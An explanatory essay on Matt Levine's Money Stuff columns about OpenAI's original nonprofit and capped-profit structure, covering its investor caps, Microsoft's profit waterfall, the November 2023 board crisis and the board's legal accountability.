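# Matt Levine's Money Stuff on OpenAI's original nonprofit and capped-profit structure

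## How OpenAI was built, and how Levine came to explain it

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 the charity set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, kept control of it, and limited how much its investors could earn. That arrangement lasted, with additions, until October 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with the more conventional one described in *Our structure*. Matt Levine, a finance columnist at Bloomberg, has explained the original arrangement many times in his newsletter, Money Stuff, mostly by asking who controls OpenAI and who gets the money, as a corporate lawyer would ask about any company.

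The charity's legal name was OpenAI, Inc., but most accounts call it the nonprofit. OpenAI called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company, meaning a business whose investors can receive profits only up to a set maximum. The mission of both was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that can act largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

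Levine's earlier jobs suited him to the subject. He worked on merger agreements at the law firm Wachtell, Lipton in the mid-2000s, then spent four years at Goldman Sachs designing equity derivatives for companies. He told Barry Ritholtz, in *Transcript* (2024), that the Goldman work was part mathematics and part finding a way through securities, tax and accounting rules. An OpenAI investor's claim resembles those derivatives because its payout changes with total profits under the terms of a contract. Levine joined Bloomberg in 2013, and by January 2024 Money Stuff had over 300,000 readers. In July 2025 he told Emmanuel Olunkwa, in *Matt Levine* (2026), that he tends "to experience the structure first", and that a nonprofit parent over a for-profit subsidiary "almost guarantees internal friction". He was speaking with some hindsight, twenty months after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief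 executive, Sam Altman, and lost the ensuing fight.

### From charity to partnership

OpenAI's nonprofit was founded with a broader purpose than the one it became known for. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes its Delaware certificate of incorporation, which gives the purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology was to benefit the public, and the charity would seek to open-source it "when applicable". Neither AGI nor safety appears in that wording. In a separate California registration, the nonprofit made a promise closer to what people remember, to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, told Rob Wiblin in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that she treats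 the Delaware certificate as the legal purpose and the California sentence as more of an aspiration.

According to Chan Loui, the nonprofit had raised only $130 million of its $1 billion goal by 2019. In its announcement of 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most dramatic AI systems also used the most computing power, and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers, and attracting and keeping talented people. Hiring was as much of a problem as computing, because a charity can't offer researchers shares as a start-up can.

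OpenAI responded by creating OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. The nonprofit was the general partner, which ran the business. Investors and employees were limited partners, who contributed money or work, shared in the profits and had little say in how the business was run. Each limited partner negotiated a cap on their returns in advance, which for first-round investors was a hundred times their investment. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. If that forecast held, the nonprofit would receive nearly all the money.

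OpenAI also claimed in the announcement that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. That may be true of the structure as a whole, but its parts were less unusual. Chan Loui pointed out that nonprofits set up for-profit subsidiaries all the time. A charity can, for example, own a spaghetti factory, pay tax on the profits and spend the rest on its charitable purpose. Firms controlled by a nonprofit have been rare in the United States since the 1970s but are more common in many European countries, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. OpenAI was different because investors and staff had claims of their own on OpenAI LP, whereas the spaghetti factory has only one owner. In Chan Loui's view, those claims later grew until they engulfed the nonprofit. Still, she did not think the 2019 decision was wrong, and she agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that OpenAI would have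 become irrelevant if it had relied on donations alone.

OpenAI tried to protect the charity's side in the paperwork. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the partnership's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. The documents opened with this notice in large purple boxes.

Only a minority of OpenAI's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict. OpenAI expressly included payouts to investors and employees among those decisions. In March 2019 the board had eight members, three of them employees (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever). One of the five outsiders was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the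 investors. OpenAI did not explain whether a foundation's stake counted as a director's own, or who would decide that a vote involved a conflict. The second omission seems more important, because almost any big decision could involve a conflict if the mission may one day require the company to give up revenue.

Most of the people moved into the partnership, which had around 100 employees at the time of the announcement. OpenAI wrote that it would use "OpenAI" to mean the partnership and call the charity "OpenAI Nonprofit". In *OpenAI*, in November 2023, Levine observed that for a few years nobody had really thought of OpenAI as a nonprofit. People saw it as a tech start-up worth $86 billion, though it was technically the subsidiary of a charity.

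### The chain of entities

Microsoft invested in 2019, in 2021 and again in January 2023. On the last occasion OpenAI (2023) wrote that it "remains a capped-profit company" under the nonprofit's governance. By that November, however, the simple partnership of 2019 had given way to a stack of companies. Crouse (2025), in *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, went through OpenAI's own chart of the stack a few weeks before the restructuring. From the top down it ran:

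1. The board of directors, which governed the nonprofit. It also had the power to determine when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's existing licences to OpenAI's technology would end.
2. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. It wholly owned and controlled the next company down, and it was one of the participants in the holding company below that.
3. OpenAI GP LLC, a management company that controlled the for-profit side. "GP" stands for general partner. Chan Loui calls it a "disregarded entity", a tax term for a company that the authorities treat as part of its owner, and describes it as simply the means by which the nonprofit controlled everything beneath.
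4. A holding company, which pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors other than Microsoft. It was the majority owner of the last company in the chain.
5. OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company itself. Microsoft put its money in at this level and held a "minority economic interest".

The chart is easier to understand as two lines running down from the nonprofit. Control ran through OpenAI GP LLC, a small management company, and money ran through the holding company. In an ordinary company, shares carry votes, so whoever holds most of the shares can elect the directors. At OpenAI, an investor could own part of the holding company, which owned most of OpenAI Global, and still be unable to elect any directors, because control stayed with the management company.

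OpenAI used to describe Microsoft on its website as a "minority owner", but in December 2023 it clarified that Microsoft had only an interest in the profits. Chan Loui thinks antitrust inquiries prompted the change, and Money Stuff's *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024) also gives antitrust as the reason. Even the word "minority" was imprecise, because Microsoft would receive 75% of one large band of OpenAI's profits, according to figures Levine took from *The Wall Street Journal* for that column.

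What became of OpenAI LP is less clear, because the chart did not name it. A forum commenter, dragonwriter, noticed the omission and guessed that the partnership might be the holding company. Chan Loui's account fits that guess, since she places the partnership above the company in which Microsoft invested. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes one subsidiary partnership that has since become an LLC, and KidzSearch's wiki file *OpenAI corporate structure* quotes a disclosure that places an "OpenAI OpCo, LLC" under OpenAI Global. If OpCo is the old partnership under a new name, the 2019 company ended up at the bottom of the structure, below newer entities. Either way, the nonprofit controlled it through OpenAI GP LLC.

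### Levine's "dumb simple model"

On 5 May 2025 Altman announced that the capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The next day Levine (2025) began *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* with his "dumb simple model" of the existing structure. In this model, a nonprofit whose mission is to build safe and beneficial AGI controls OpenAI. A for-profit company employs the staff, raises the money, builds the models and sells them. Its ownership is complicated because employees, venture capitalists and Microsoft are all entitled to different cash flows from its future profits, which until recently were capped for every investor.

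Levine's version has two entities where OpenAI's chart had four. It leaves out OpenAI GP LLC and the holding company, and the verb "controls" covers both the management company and the contracts. For most purposes this loses very little. The nonprofit owned all of OpenAI GP LLC, so treating them as one entity still shows correctly who was in charge. Levine told Olunkwa that he picked up the habit of simplifying at Goldman, where he and his colleagues would fly out to see a company's finance chief and explain a complicated trade in three sentences. He described the aim as "telling the simplest true story".

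The third part is the most complicated and probably the most useful. Levine describes ownership as a set of claims on cash, each with its own terms. When he asked in Money Stuff in October 2024 who owned OpenAI, he answered with a payment schedule. The usual description, a percentage, works less well for a company in which an investor's share of the profits depends on how large the profits turn out to be.

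The three-part model leaves out some details that matter. OpenAI created the for-profit company's duty to put the mission first by contract, in the LLC's operating agreement (the document that sets the rights of the company's members). The duty did not follow automatically from having a charity on top, as the campaigners of Not For Private Gain stressed in a letter opposing the restructuring. They argued that it would not carry over by default into a new kind of company. A reader who knows only the three-part model would have no reason to worry about that. The model also omits the voting rule for directors with a financial stake and the reason for Microsoft's odd title, which depends on where in the corporate structure it invested.

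The model also describes OpenAI's structure at only one point in time. The phrase "until recently" reflects the fact that by May 2025 some investors no longer had a cap, whereas in 2019 every investor had one. Levine had anticipated this change in a footnote to the October 2024 column, where he guessed that the $750 million Microsoft had put into that autumn's funding round was "probably more like common equity" than like Microsoft's older, capped claim.

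### When the columns appeared

Levine wrote in 2025 that he had "always" had this model, but the structure is much older than any of his known commentary on it. The earliest item about AI on the programmer Simon Willison's page of favourite Levine quotations, *3 items tagged "mattlevine"*, is from 3 May 2023. It concerns companies that might face shareholder lawsuits for failing to warn that AI could hurt their business, not OpenAI's structure. The first known column on the structure is from Monday 20 November 2023, three days after Altman's dismissal. Fortune (2023) was quoting it by Tuesday, the day Levine's column on OpenAI as a nonprofit appeared. Levine may well have written about OpenAI between March 2019 and January 2023, while it was putting the structure together, but no such column has surfaced. The known columns therefore explain the structure when it was already in trouble and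 its problems were easier to see.

Levine kept writing about OpenAI. In June 2024, Willison's *4 posts tagged "matt-levine"* quoted his remark that OpenAI, founded to build AGI free of commercial pressure, occasionally "shoots out a new AI firm" founded to escape the commercial pressure at OpenAI. Levine's column on Microsoft's stake appeared on 21 October 2024, and his "dumb simple model" followed on 6 May 2025.

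In *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (15 October 2025), Levine quoted an answer Altman gave in the spring of 2019. The journalist Connie Loizos had asked him at a live StrictlyVC event how OpenAI was going to make money (AI Now Institute, 2024). Altman said that OpenAI had never had any revenue, had no current plans for any and had no idea how it might one day get some. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system to find them a return. The audience laughed. At the time, OpenAI LP was at most a few months old, and its first investors had already put their money in. In *OpenAI Will Own Some Users* (1 December 2025), written after the capped-profit company was gone, Levine recalled his own summary of the plan: "We will create God and then ask it for money."

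## What investors were promised: the profit cap and the donation warning

Investors in OpenAI got even less in writing than Altman's "soft promise". The operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company in which Microsoft invested, opened with a notice that the investment was high-risk and that investors could lose what they put in. Lawyers for any start-up would include that warning, but the rest of the notice was more unusual, and some of it took away rights that investors normally have.

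### The warning

OpenAI wrote that the company existed to advance the nonprofit's mission, and that its duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The same wording is on the cover of the April 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), the company that held employees' stakes. Directors of an ordinary company must run it in the interests of its shareholders, who can sue if the directors plainly don't. Delaware law lets the members of an LLC rewrite such duties by contract, and OpenAI's investors agreed to put the mission first. If OpenAI later decided not to sell a profitable product because it considered the product unsafe, an investor who had signed would have very little basis to sue.

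OpenAI also wrote that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one. It reserved the right to put any or all of its cash flow into research and development "without any obligation to the Members", meaning the investors. This is probably the harshest term in the notice, though it isn't the one people quote. Investors' returns were already capped, and under this clause OpenAI could in principle earn billions, spend all of it on computers and never pay them anything.

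OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". This wording had almost no legal effect. A donor gives money away, whereas an OpenAI investor received a membership interest with a contractual claim on profits. The heise online headline *Investments are donations* therefore goes further than the contract did. The warning mainly protected OpenAI, because an investor who had read it could hardly claim later that OpenAI had promised a return. Microsoft didn't bargain like a donor. Its 2023 deal also included exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology and a right to place 20 of its engineers at OpenAI, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

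OpenAI explained the donation advice by saying that after AGI it may be "difficult to know what role money will play". This explanation doesn't change anyone's rights, but it is the part Levine enjoys most. Risk warnings normally list ways a business might fail, but this one, in a contract for dividing up money, described how OpenAI might succeed so completely that the payout would be pointless. In Money Stuff's *Who Owns OpenAI?* (October 2024), Levine wrote that it gave him "physical pain" that he had never told a Goldman client not to worry about a derivative's valuation on those grounds. He called it "an absolutely perfect thing to write in a financial model", and hoped that AI tools would put it in all their own models.

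### How high the caps were

Although OpenAI and its investors were unsure whether money would matter, they negotiated the amounts with some care. The first round's cap was 100 times the investment. The University of Michigan invested $20 million, and court documents list a $2 billion target for its stake. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* describes the stake as "now worth two billion", but that was the most Michigan could receive under the cap, not the stake's value. Michigan would receive that much only if OpenAI made enormous profits and paid them out.

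Later investors negotiated their own caps. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it expected the multiples to fall as it made progress, since later investors would be taking less risk. Microsoft's caps followed that pattern. The figures come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. An online dossier of the filings, *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, lists a separate "target redemption" for each of Microsoft's main investments:

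| Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (2019) | $20 billion | 20 |
| $2 billion (2021) | $12 billion | 6 |
| $10 billion (January 2023) | $60 billion | 6 |

These add up to $92 billion on $13 billion invested, or about seven times the money. The total matches the target in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) covered when they came out in court. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* gives Microsoft a cap of 100 times its initial investment, but that multiple applied to first-round investors and never to Microsoft.

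When Musk's lawyer suggested that $92 billion was "not bad", Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him to write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'" instead. This is a fair reading of the contract, because the target was the maximum return and the reinvestment clause meant that no minimum was guaranteed.

Employees had the largest target, at $150 billion for Aestas, but their claim to it was less secure than the outside investors'. Their stakes normally vested over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest monthly, and employees couldn't sell without the company's consent. Under the agreement, anyone who left would lose all their units, including vested ones, unless they signed a general release of claims against the company within 60 days.

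The nonprofit had a capped claim too. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that the 2023 agreement valued the nonprofit's contribution of intellectual property at $60.8 million and gave it a target of $6.08 billion, again 100 times that contribution. OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay everyone's target in full. The nonprofit's target was about 2.2% of that total, and Microsoft's was about 15 times larger. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution had really been 15 times more important. His comparison leaves out the nonprofit's main asset, which was its right to everything left over once the others had been paid. But that right was only worth having if OpenAI made more than $275 billion, and that threshold was set to change.

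### The 20% rise

The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) summarises a January 2023 report by the technology site The Information that OpenAI was changing the caps so that they could grow by 20% a year. The trial confirmed at least part of this when Nadella was questioned about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. According to GeekWire, a footnote in the memo had the 20% increases starting in 2025. Luciano-Adams writes that the target would also rise with inflation.

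The accounts differ on how much of Microsoft's claim would grow. Luciano-Adams applies the increase to the whole $92 billion, which would reach about $191 billion after four rises, before inflation. The dossier applies it only to the $60 billion target from 2023, which would bring the total to about $156 billion. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same growth to the original 100x cap and gets 250x by 2030 and 9,540x by 2050. Nothing in the dossier shows that the first-round caps grew this way, so those multiples are best read as an illustration of compound growth.

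Even on the narrower reading, the annual increase changed the deal. A fixed cap becomes less of a burden as a company grows, but a cap that rises 20% a year behaves like a debt at 20% interest, except that the company never has to repay it. OpenAI could spend its cash on research for as long as it liked, but each year it did so further delayed the nonprofit's share of the profits. Schizer made the same complaint in court, saying the increases would come out of the residual that was supposed to go to the charity.

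### Microsoft's waterfall

Levine knew none of the court figures in October 2024. He had *The Wall Street Journal*'s account of the order in which OpenAI would pay out its profits, an arrangement that bankers call a waterfall because money fills one level before spilling into the next. For Microsoft the levels were:

1. Nothing from the first $194 million, all of which was due to earlier investors.
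2. 75% of the next $17.3 billion. Early investors and employees shared the remaining quarter.
3. 49% of further profits until Microsoft reached its cap, with 41% for employees, 8% for other investors and 2% for the nonprofit.
4. Nothing after that.

The newspaper's account didn't supply the cap, so Levine made one up. He took ten times Microsoft's $13.75 billion, or $137.5 billion, as "a plausible order of magnitude" and said that he was using it only as an illustration. He then ran different lifetime profits through the waterfall:

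| OpenAI's total profits | Microsoft receives | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | nothing | 0% |
| $1 billion | $600 million | 60% |
| $10 billion | $7.35 billion | 73.5% |
| $20 billion | $14.2 billion | 71% |
| $157 billion | $81.3 billion | 51.8% |
| $1 trillion | $137.5 billion | 13.75% |

The $157 billion row matters most, because investors had just valued OpenAI at that price. Microsoft gets nothing from the first level, about $13 billion from the second, and $68.4 billion from the third, which is 49% of the remaining $139.5 billion. Levine wrote that Microsoft owned "a little bit of 0% of OpenAI, a chunk of 75%", and mostly 49%.

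Microsoft's share of total profits peaks at about 74%, when profits reach $17.5 billion and the tier that pays it 75% ends. After that it gets 49 cents of each dollar, so its overall share falls towards 49%. Once Microsoft reaches its cap, it gets nothing more and its share falls much faster. Levine noted that at a quadrillion dollars of profit, the share rounds to zero.

### The $272 billion figure

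Levine's $137.5 billion cap takes effect when total profits reach about $272 billion. That figure comes from subtracting the $13 billion that Microsoft has already received from the cap, dividing the result by 0.49 and adding back the first $17.5 billion of profits.

A better number was already in print. *Fortune* had seen documents describing the deal in January 2023, and according to The Decoder's summary of its report, Microsoft would get back its $13 billion investment plus $92 billion in profits, or $105 billion in all. Microsoft would reach that total at about $205 billion of profits. The court figures suggest an even lower point, because the targets in the dossier are multiples of the money invested, so the $92 billion seems to include the original $13 billion. If so, Microsoft would hit its cap at about $179 billion.

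Levine's main result is unaffected because $157 billion is below all three thresholds, so Microsoft's share there is 51.8% whichever cap is right. In the trillion-dollar row, however, 13.75% becomes 10.5% or 9.2%. Levine guessed in a footnote that Microsoft might have several caps because it had invested in several rounds, and the dossier supports that guess.

After the 2025 restructuring, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that Levine had "estimated the old profit cap only going up to about $272 billion". That figure was an illustration, not an estimate of the actual cap. It was the level of OpenAI's profits at which an invented cap on Microsoft would take effect. By coincidence, it is very close to the $275 billion in Schizer's testimony, the point at which everyone would have been paid and the nonprofit would start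 to collect the rest. So the number was about right for Mowshowitz's purpose, which was to show how much the charity stood to lose if OpenAI became worth trillions.

Schizer's figure also corrects the last step of Levine's waterfall. Levine wrote that above Microsoft's cap all the profits would go to the nonprofit. But by the time Microsoft had its $92 billion, employees would have received at most about $70 billion of their $150 billion. Most of the next $96 billion or so would have gone to them and to other investors, and only then would the nonprofit have collected everything. (The Decoder's summary of *Fortune* assigns the $150 billion to venture capitalists, while the dossier assigns it to Aestas. The nonprofit waits either way.)

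### Arguing about the future

By October 2024 OpenAI wanted to replace these claims with ordinary shares, which required converting the waterfall into a single percentage. Microsoft hired Morgan Stanley and OpenAI hired Goldman Sachs. In Levine's telling, Morgan Stanley had to argue that OpenAI's profits would be fairly small, which would entitle Microsoft to about 75% of the stock, while Goldman had to argue that the profits would be astronomical and that Microsoft should be happy with 10%. Levine called this a standard negotiation over valuation, though it was odd for Microsoft to argue that a company it had backed for years would earn less. He assumed Goldman would put the donation warning on the first page of its presentation.

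Levine wrote that Goldman, OpenAI's banker, could also argue the opposite, that the company would barely make any money, since Microsoft got nothing from the first $194 million, but he thought this argument "seems harder."

Levine admitted in a footnote that his 51.8% was crude and that he was treating the present value of future profits as the profits themselves. The problem is bigger than he suggested, because the waterfall depends on the profits OpenAI actually makes, and $157 billion was at best an average over very different futures. Suppose OpenAI has a one-in-ten chance of making $1.57 trillion and otherwise makes nothing, so that the average is still $157 billion. Microsoft would then collect Levine's $137.5 billion only one time in ten, so its claim would be worth $13.75 billion on average, or under 9% of the total. Goldman's case therefore grew stronger the more OpenAI's value depended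 on a small chance of enormous profits, even if both banks agreed on the price of the whole company.

Microsoft would not want too large a stake, because that could attract antitrust regulators. Levine assumed that if Microsoft's bankers arrived at 54%, they would round it down to 49%.

### Asking the AI

In a November 2023 hypothetical quoted by Willison (2023), Levine imagined OpenAI building a benign superintelligence, after which its board pays the investors their capped return and says "bye". The investors protest, but they have no legal recourse because "that is what they agreed to". Capitalism then ends, so the capped return is presumably worth little to them.

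The waterfall set out how profits would be divided, but in 2019 nobody knew where they would come from. OpenAI acknowledged this in its announcement that March, saying it hoped to figure out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Altman's plan to ask the finished system for the answer was close to published company policy, although he conceded that it sounded like an episode of the sitcom *Silicon Valley*. Levine's line about creating God and asking for money is only a slight exaggeration. If anything, it overstates what investors were promised, since the first of them could receive at most a hundred times what they had put in, and OpenAI was free to spend that money on research instead.

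## Who controlled OpenAI: the org chart, the board's duty and the money

The investors who accepted these terms also had no vote on who ran the company. On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive because, OpenAI (2023) announced, he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders without equity, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Over the weekend OpenAI's investors pressed for Altman's return, but the board instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, and Microsoft offered Altman his own research group. By Monday nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the board resigned. Fortune reported that Sutskever also signed it and wrote that he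 deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. On Tuesday night the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive without his board seat, and D'Angelo was the only director to stay, joined by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Altman and Taylor wrote in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer.

### "Controls" and "MONEY"

Levine published "Who Controls OpenAI?" on the Monday, when Altman still seemed to be on his way to Microsoft. The column's first chart was a standard org chart, in which the board "controls" the for-profit company and Microsoft is a "minority owner". The second, according to O'Reilly's *The big takeaways from the chaos at OpenAI* (2023), showed the same structure with "MONEY" written over Microsoft's stake. Levine then asked whether "controls" or "MONEY" showed who controlled OpenAI. A commenter on Kottke's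 blog admired the trick of annotating a boring org chart "to make the actual relationship clear".

Legally, Levine wrote, the board "has all the governance rights, and the investors have none" (quoted in Aspan, 2023, *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*). Governance rights are powers to decide, such as electing directors or dismissing a chief executive. The investors, however, had the money. The board could go on running OpenAI forever "as a technical matter of controlling the relevant legal entities", but he asked what the point would be if everyone had left for Microsoft.

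Microsoft's leverage over the board came from what OpenAI would need next, not from the money Microsoft had already handed over. Much of the investment reportedly took the form of cloud computing credits, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes Altman telling an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Microsoft could also afford to hire the whole staff and offered to match their pay. That made the employees' threat to quit believable, because they could leave together and keep working with Altman. Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery observed that if they had, Microsoft would in effect have bought OpenAI for nothing, with no risk of an antitrust suit.

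The board still had real control over OpenAI. It dismissed the head of an $86 billion company without asking the company's largest investor, and nobody had the legal power to overrule it. When the board gave in, it negotiated terms under which Altman lost his board seat and accepted an independent review of the events. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Investors in an ordinary start-up could have called a meeting and replaced the directors, but OpenAI's investors had to persuade the directors to replace themselves, which took a threat of mass resignation by the staff.

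Levine's account of the board's motive is less well supported. In a passage quoted in Tynan's *The future of AI is the revenge of Clippy*, he wrote that the board "apparently" thought Altman was commercialising ChatGPT too aggressively and feared a rogue AI. He also called those fears "a metaphor for Silicon Valley capitalism", in which the board stopped a chief executive who cared too much about market share. The board's announcement did not give products or safety as a reason for the dismissal. Toner said after leaving that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and later press reports described an attempt by Altman to get her off the board and complaints from senior staff about his conduct. The metaphor fails if the board wasn't worried about commerce, but the argument about control still holds, because the board's powers and the staff's ability to leave didn't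 depend on the reason for the dismissal.

### When the board could have won

Levine's hypothetical about a benign superintelligence, which Willison posted the same Monday, describes the opposite case. In it, the board pays off the investors, who have no legal way to object, and soon nobody needs "any Microsoft products".

Levine's story is right about the contracts, or even generous to the investors, who had no guarantee of a payout. The board wins in the story because OpenAI no longer depends on anyone. A company with a superintelligence can presumably do without Microsoft's servers, and perhaps without its own engineers, so the only question left is who has the legal right to decide. In November 2023 OpenAI still needed both the servers and the engineers. The structure gave the board the final say at the end of the project, but to get there the board had to keep the investors and staff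 on its side for years, and they could foresee that ending as well as Levine could.

### A charity with a conditional mission

In Tuesday's column, Levine looked at OpenAI as a charity rather than a start-up. A charity has a mission, a staff to carry it out and a board to check that they do. The staff is often more committed to the mission than the directors, who have other jobs and attend occasional meetings. But employees also have rent to pay. At a charity that feeds the homeless, the next dollar can go to food or to salaries, and when the staff's interests conflict with the clients', the board must decide between them.

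OpenAI's mission made this ordinary problem much worse. Levine paraphrased the mission as "build AI, but not too much of it, or too quickly, or too commercially". To build AGI first, the charity had to hire talented, driven people, who would probably be keener on AI than the mission called for. People who were very nervous about AGI would fit the mission better but probably wouldn't build it first. So, in Levine's account, the board hires the enthusiasts and watches them closely.

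The employees' letter complained that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Levine's response was "Yes!" The mission was to build AGI if it was safe, and if it wasn't, the right course was to "delete the code and burn down the building". The board had to be able to make that decision because the staff couldn't. They had come to do the work, and they held equity that they were about to sell at the $86 billion valuation.

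OpenAI's own people had described the mission in similar terms. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." He said the aim was for AGI to go well for the world. OpenAI's Charter likewise counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve that outcome. On this view, even Levine's version, in which OpenAI tries to be first, gives the company too large a role.

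The conditional mission also explains why OpenAI was harder to run than other charity-controlled companies. Felix Salmon of Axios, whom Aspan quotes, compared it with Patagonia and Novo Nordisk, where the business makes money and the nonprofit spends it. A charity that owns a clothing company has no reason to want lower sales, but OpenAI's board might one day have had to stop the company from selling its main product.

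But Levine had doubts about the board. He called the directors "outside kibbitzers" and said he would probably bet on the staff being right, since they knew what they were talking about, although they "also kinda like building AI". He noted that a charity can replace its directors fairly easily but is in trouble if the whole staff quits. He also thought destroying OpenAI probably wouldn't prevent a rogue AI, because competitors would "gleefully hire the staff".

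That last doubt deserved more than a remark in brackets. The board's duty was to the outcome for humanity, so closing the company would serve the mission only if it made a bad outcome less likely. By Monday the staff could move to Microsoft, whose directors answered to shareholders. Destroying OpenAI would have moved much the same people and work to a company where no charity could stop them. The statement in the letter was correct in principle, but it looks much worse as a plan for that week, unless the board thought the delay alone was worth having.

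### Pricing the nonprofit

On 27 November, with Altman back, Levine asked what OpenAI should now be worth. In the opening of his column, excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Still an $86 Billion Nonprofit*, he recalled that investors had been about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation when Altman's dismissal seemed to cut the company's value to zero. He suggested that OpenAI might now be worth less, because investors had learned how fragile it was, or more, because the weaknesses had always been there and Altman's victory would make the company "less weird and nonprofit-y".

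The price of employees' shares barely moved. Their sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, and OpenAI was already discussing new funding at $100 billion or more in late December 2023. Neither valuation isolates the effect of governance, because the business was growing quickly at the same time.

If weaker nonprofit control made the company worth more to investors, as Levine's second answer suggests, then that control was an asset, and the nonprofit had just given up some of it without payment. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, made a related argument in a January 2024 letter to California's attorney general. It wanted the nonprofit, if OpenAI ever converted to a for-profit, to receive a control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to run a company. It argued that the premium should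 be unusually large because new owners could turn the whole business towards profit.

### Microsoft's new label

Public Citizen also quoted Levine's remark in the 27 November column that Microsoft could tell OpenAI's board what to do "even without having a board seat". The remark was awkward for Microsoft because by 8 December US antitrust officials were making preliminary inquiries into its investment. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023) cited a person familiar with the matter, who said Microsoft had not reported the deal to them because its stake did not amount to control under US law. OpenAI's charitable status also helped, since merger law did not require buyers to report acquisitions of noncorporate entities. Microsoft's spokesperson said that it "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was only entitled to a share of profit distributions.

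Around the same time, OpenAI changed Microsoft's label in its website chart from "minority owner" to "minority economic interest" without updating the page's June date. Today in the Markets reported that OpenAI confirmed it had changed the wording to clarify Microsoft's position, and that the underlying agreement was the same. The new label was accurate, and it was a more formal version of the word "MONEY", which Levine had written on the same part of the chart.

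British regulators were asking something close to Levine's question. The Competition and Markets Authority said it would examine whether the partnership gave one party "material influence, de facto control or more than 50% of the voting rights" over the other, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI sneaks out website update, no longer lists Microsoft as minority owner*. Only the last test depends on votes, so OpenAI's new label for Microsoft could help show that Microsoft had no shares to vote, but it could do little to help with the other two tests after a week in which Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff.

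### Whom the board answered to

Levine had asked on the Tuesday whom the board itself answered to, and suggested, half joking, "no one? Their own consciences?" Under charity law, directors of a nonprofit owe duties of care and loyalty, as company directors do, but they owe them to the charity's purposes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that typically only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. OpenAI's board was supposed to act for humanity, but members of the public generally could not sue if it failed to do so.

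Public Citizen pointed out that California's attorney general has primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets and can ask a court to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. The assets must then go to another charity with similar aims. When Blue Cross of California moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, the state made it hand over more than $3.2 billion to health foundations. Public Citizen asked the attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI's for-profit side had taken control of the nonprofit and, if it had, to seek the nonprofit's dissolution.

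None of this helped the board in November 2023. The fight lasted four days, and Public Citizen sent its letter seven weeks after Altman's return. Even a faster official could have done little to help the board hold out. An attorney general can sue directors who abandon a charity's purpose, but can't make 700 employees stay or force Microsoft to keep supplying computers.

Directors could sue too, but three of the four who had dismissed Altman were gone. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued in 2024 over OpenAI's shift from its original purpose and lost in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Levine's "no one?" was therefore legally wrong, though fairly close to the truth in practice that week. It was less accurate in 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware pressured OpenAI into changing its restructuring plans.

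### Amoral drift

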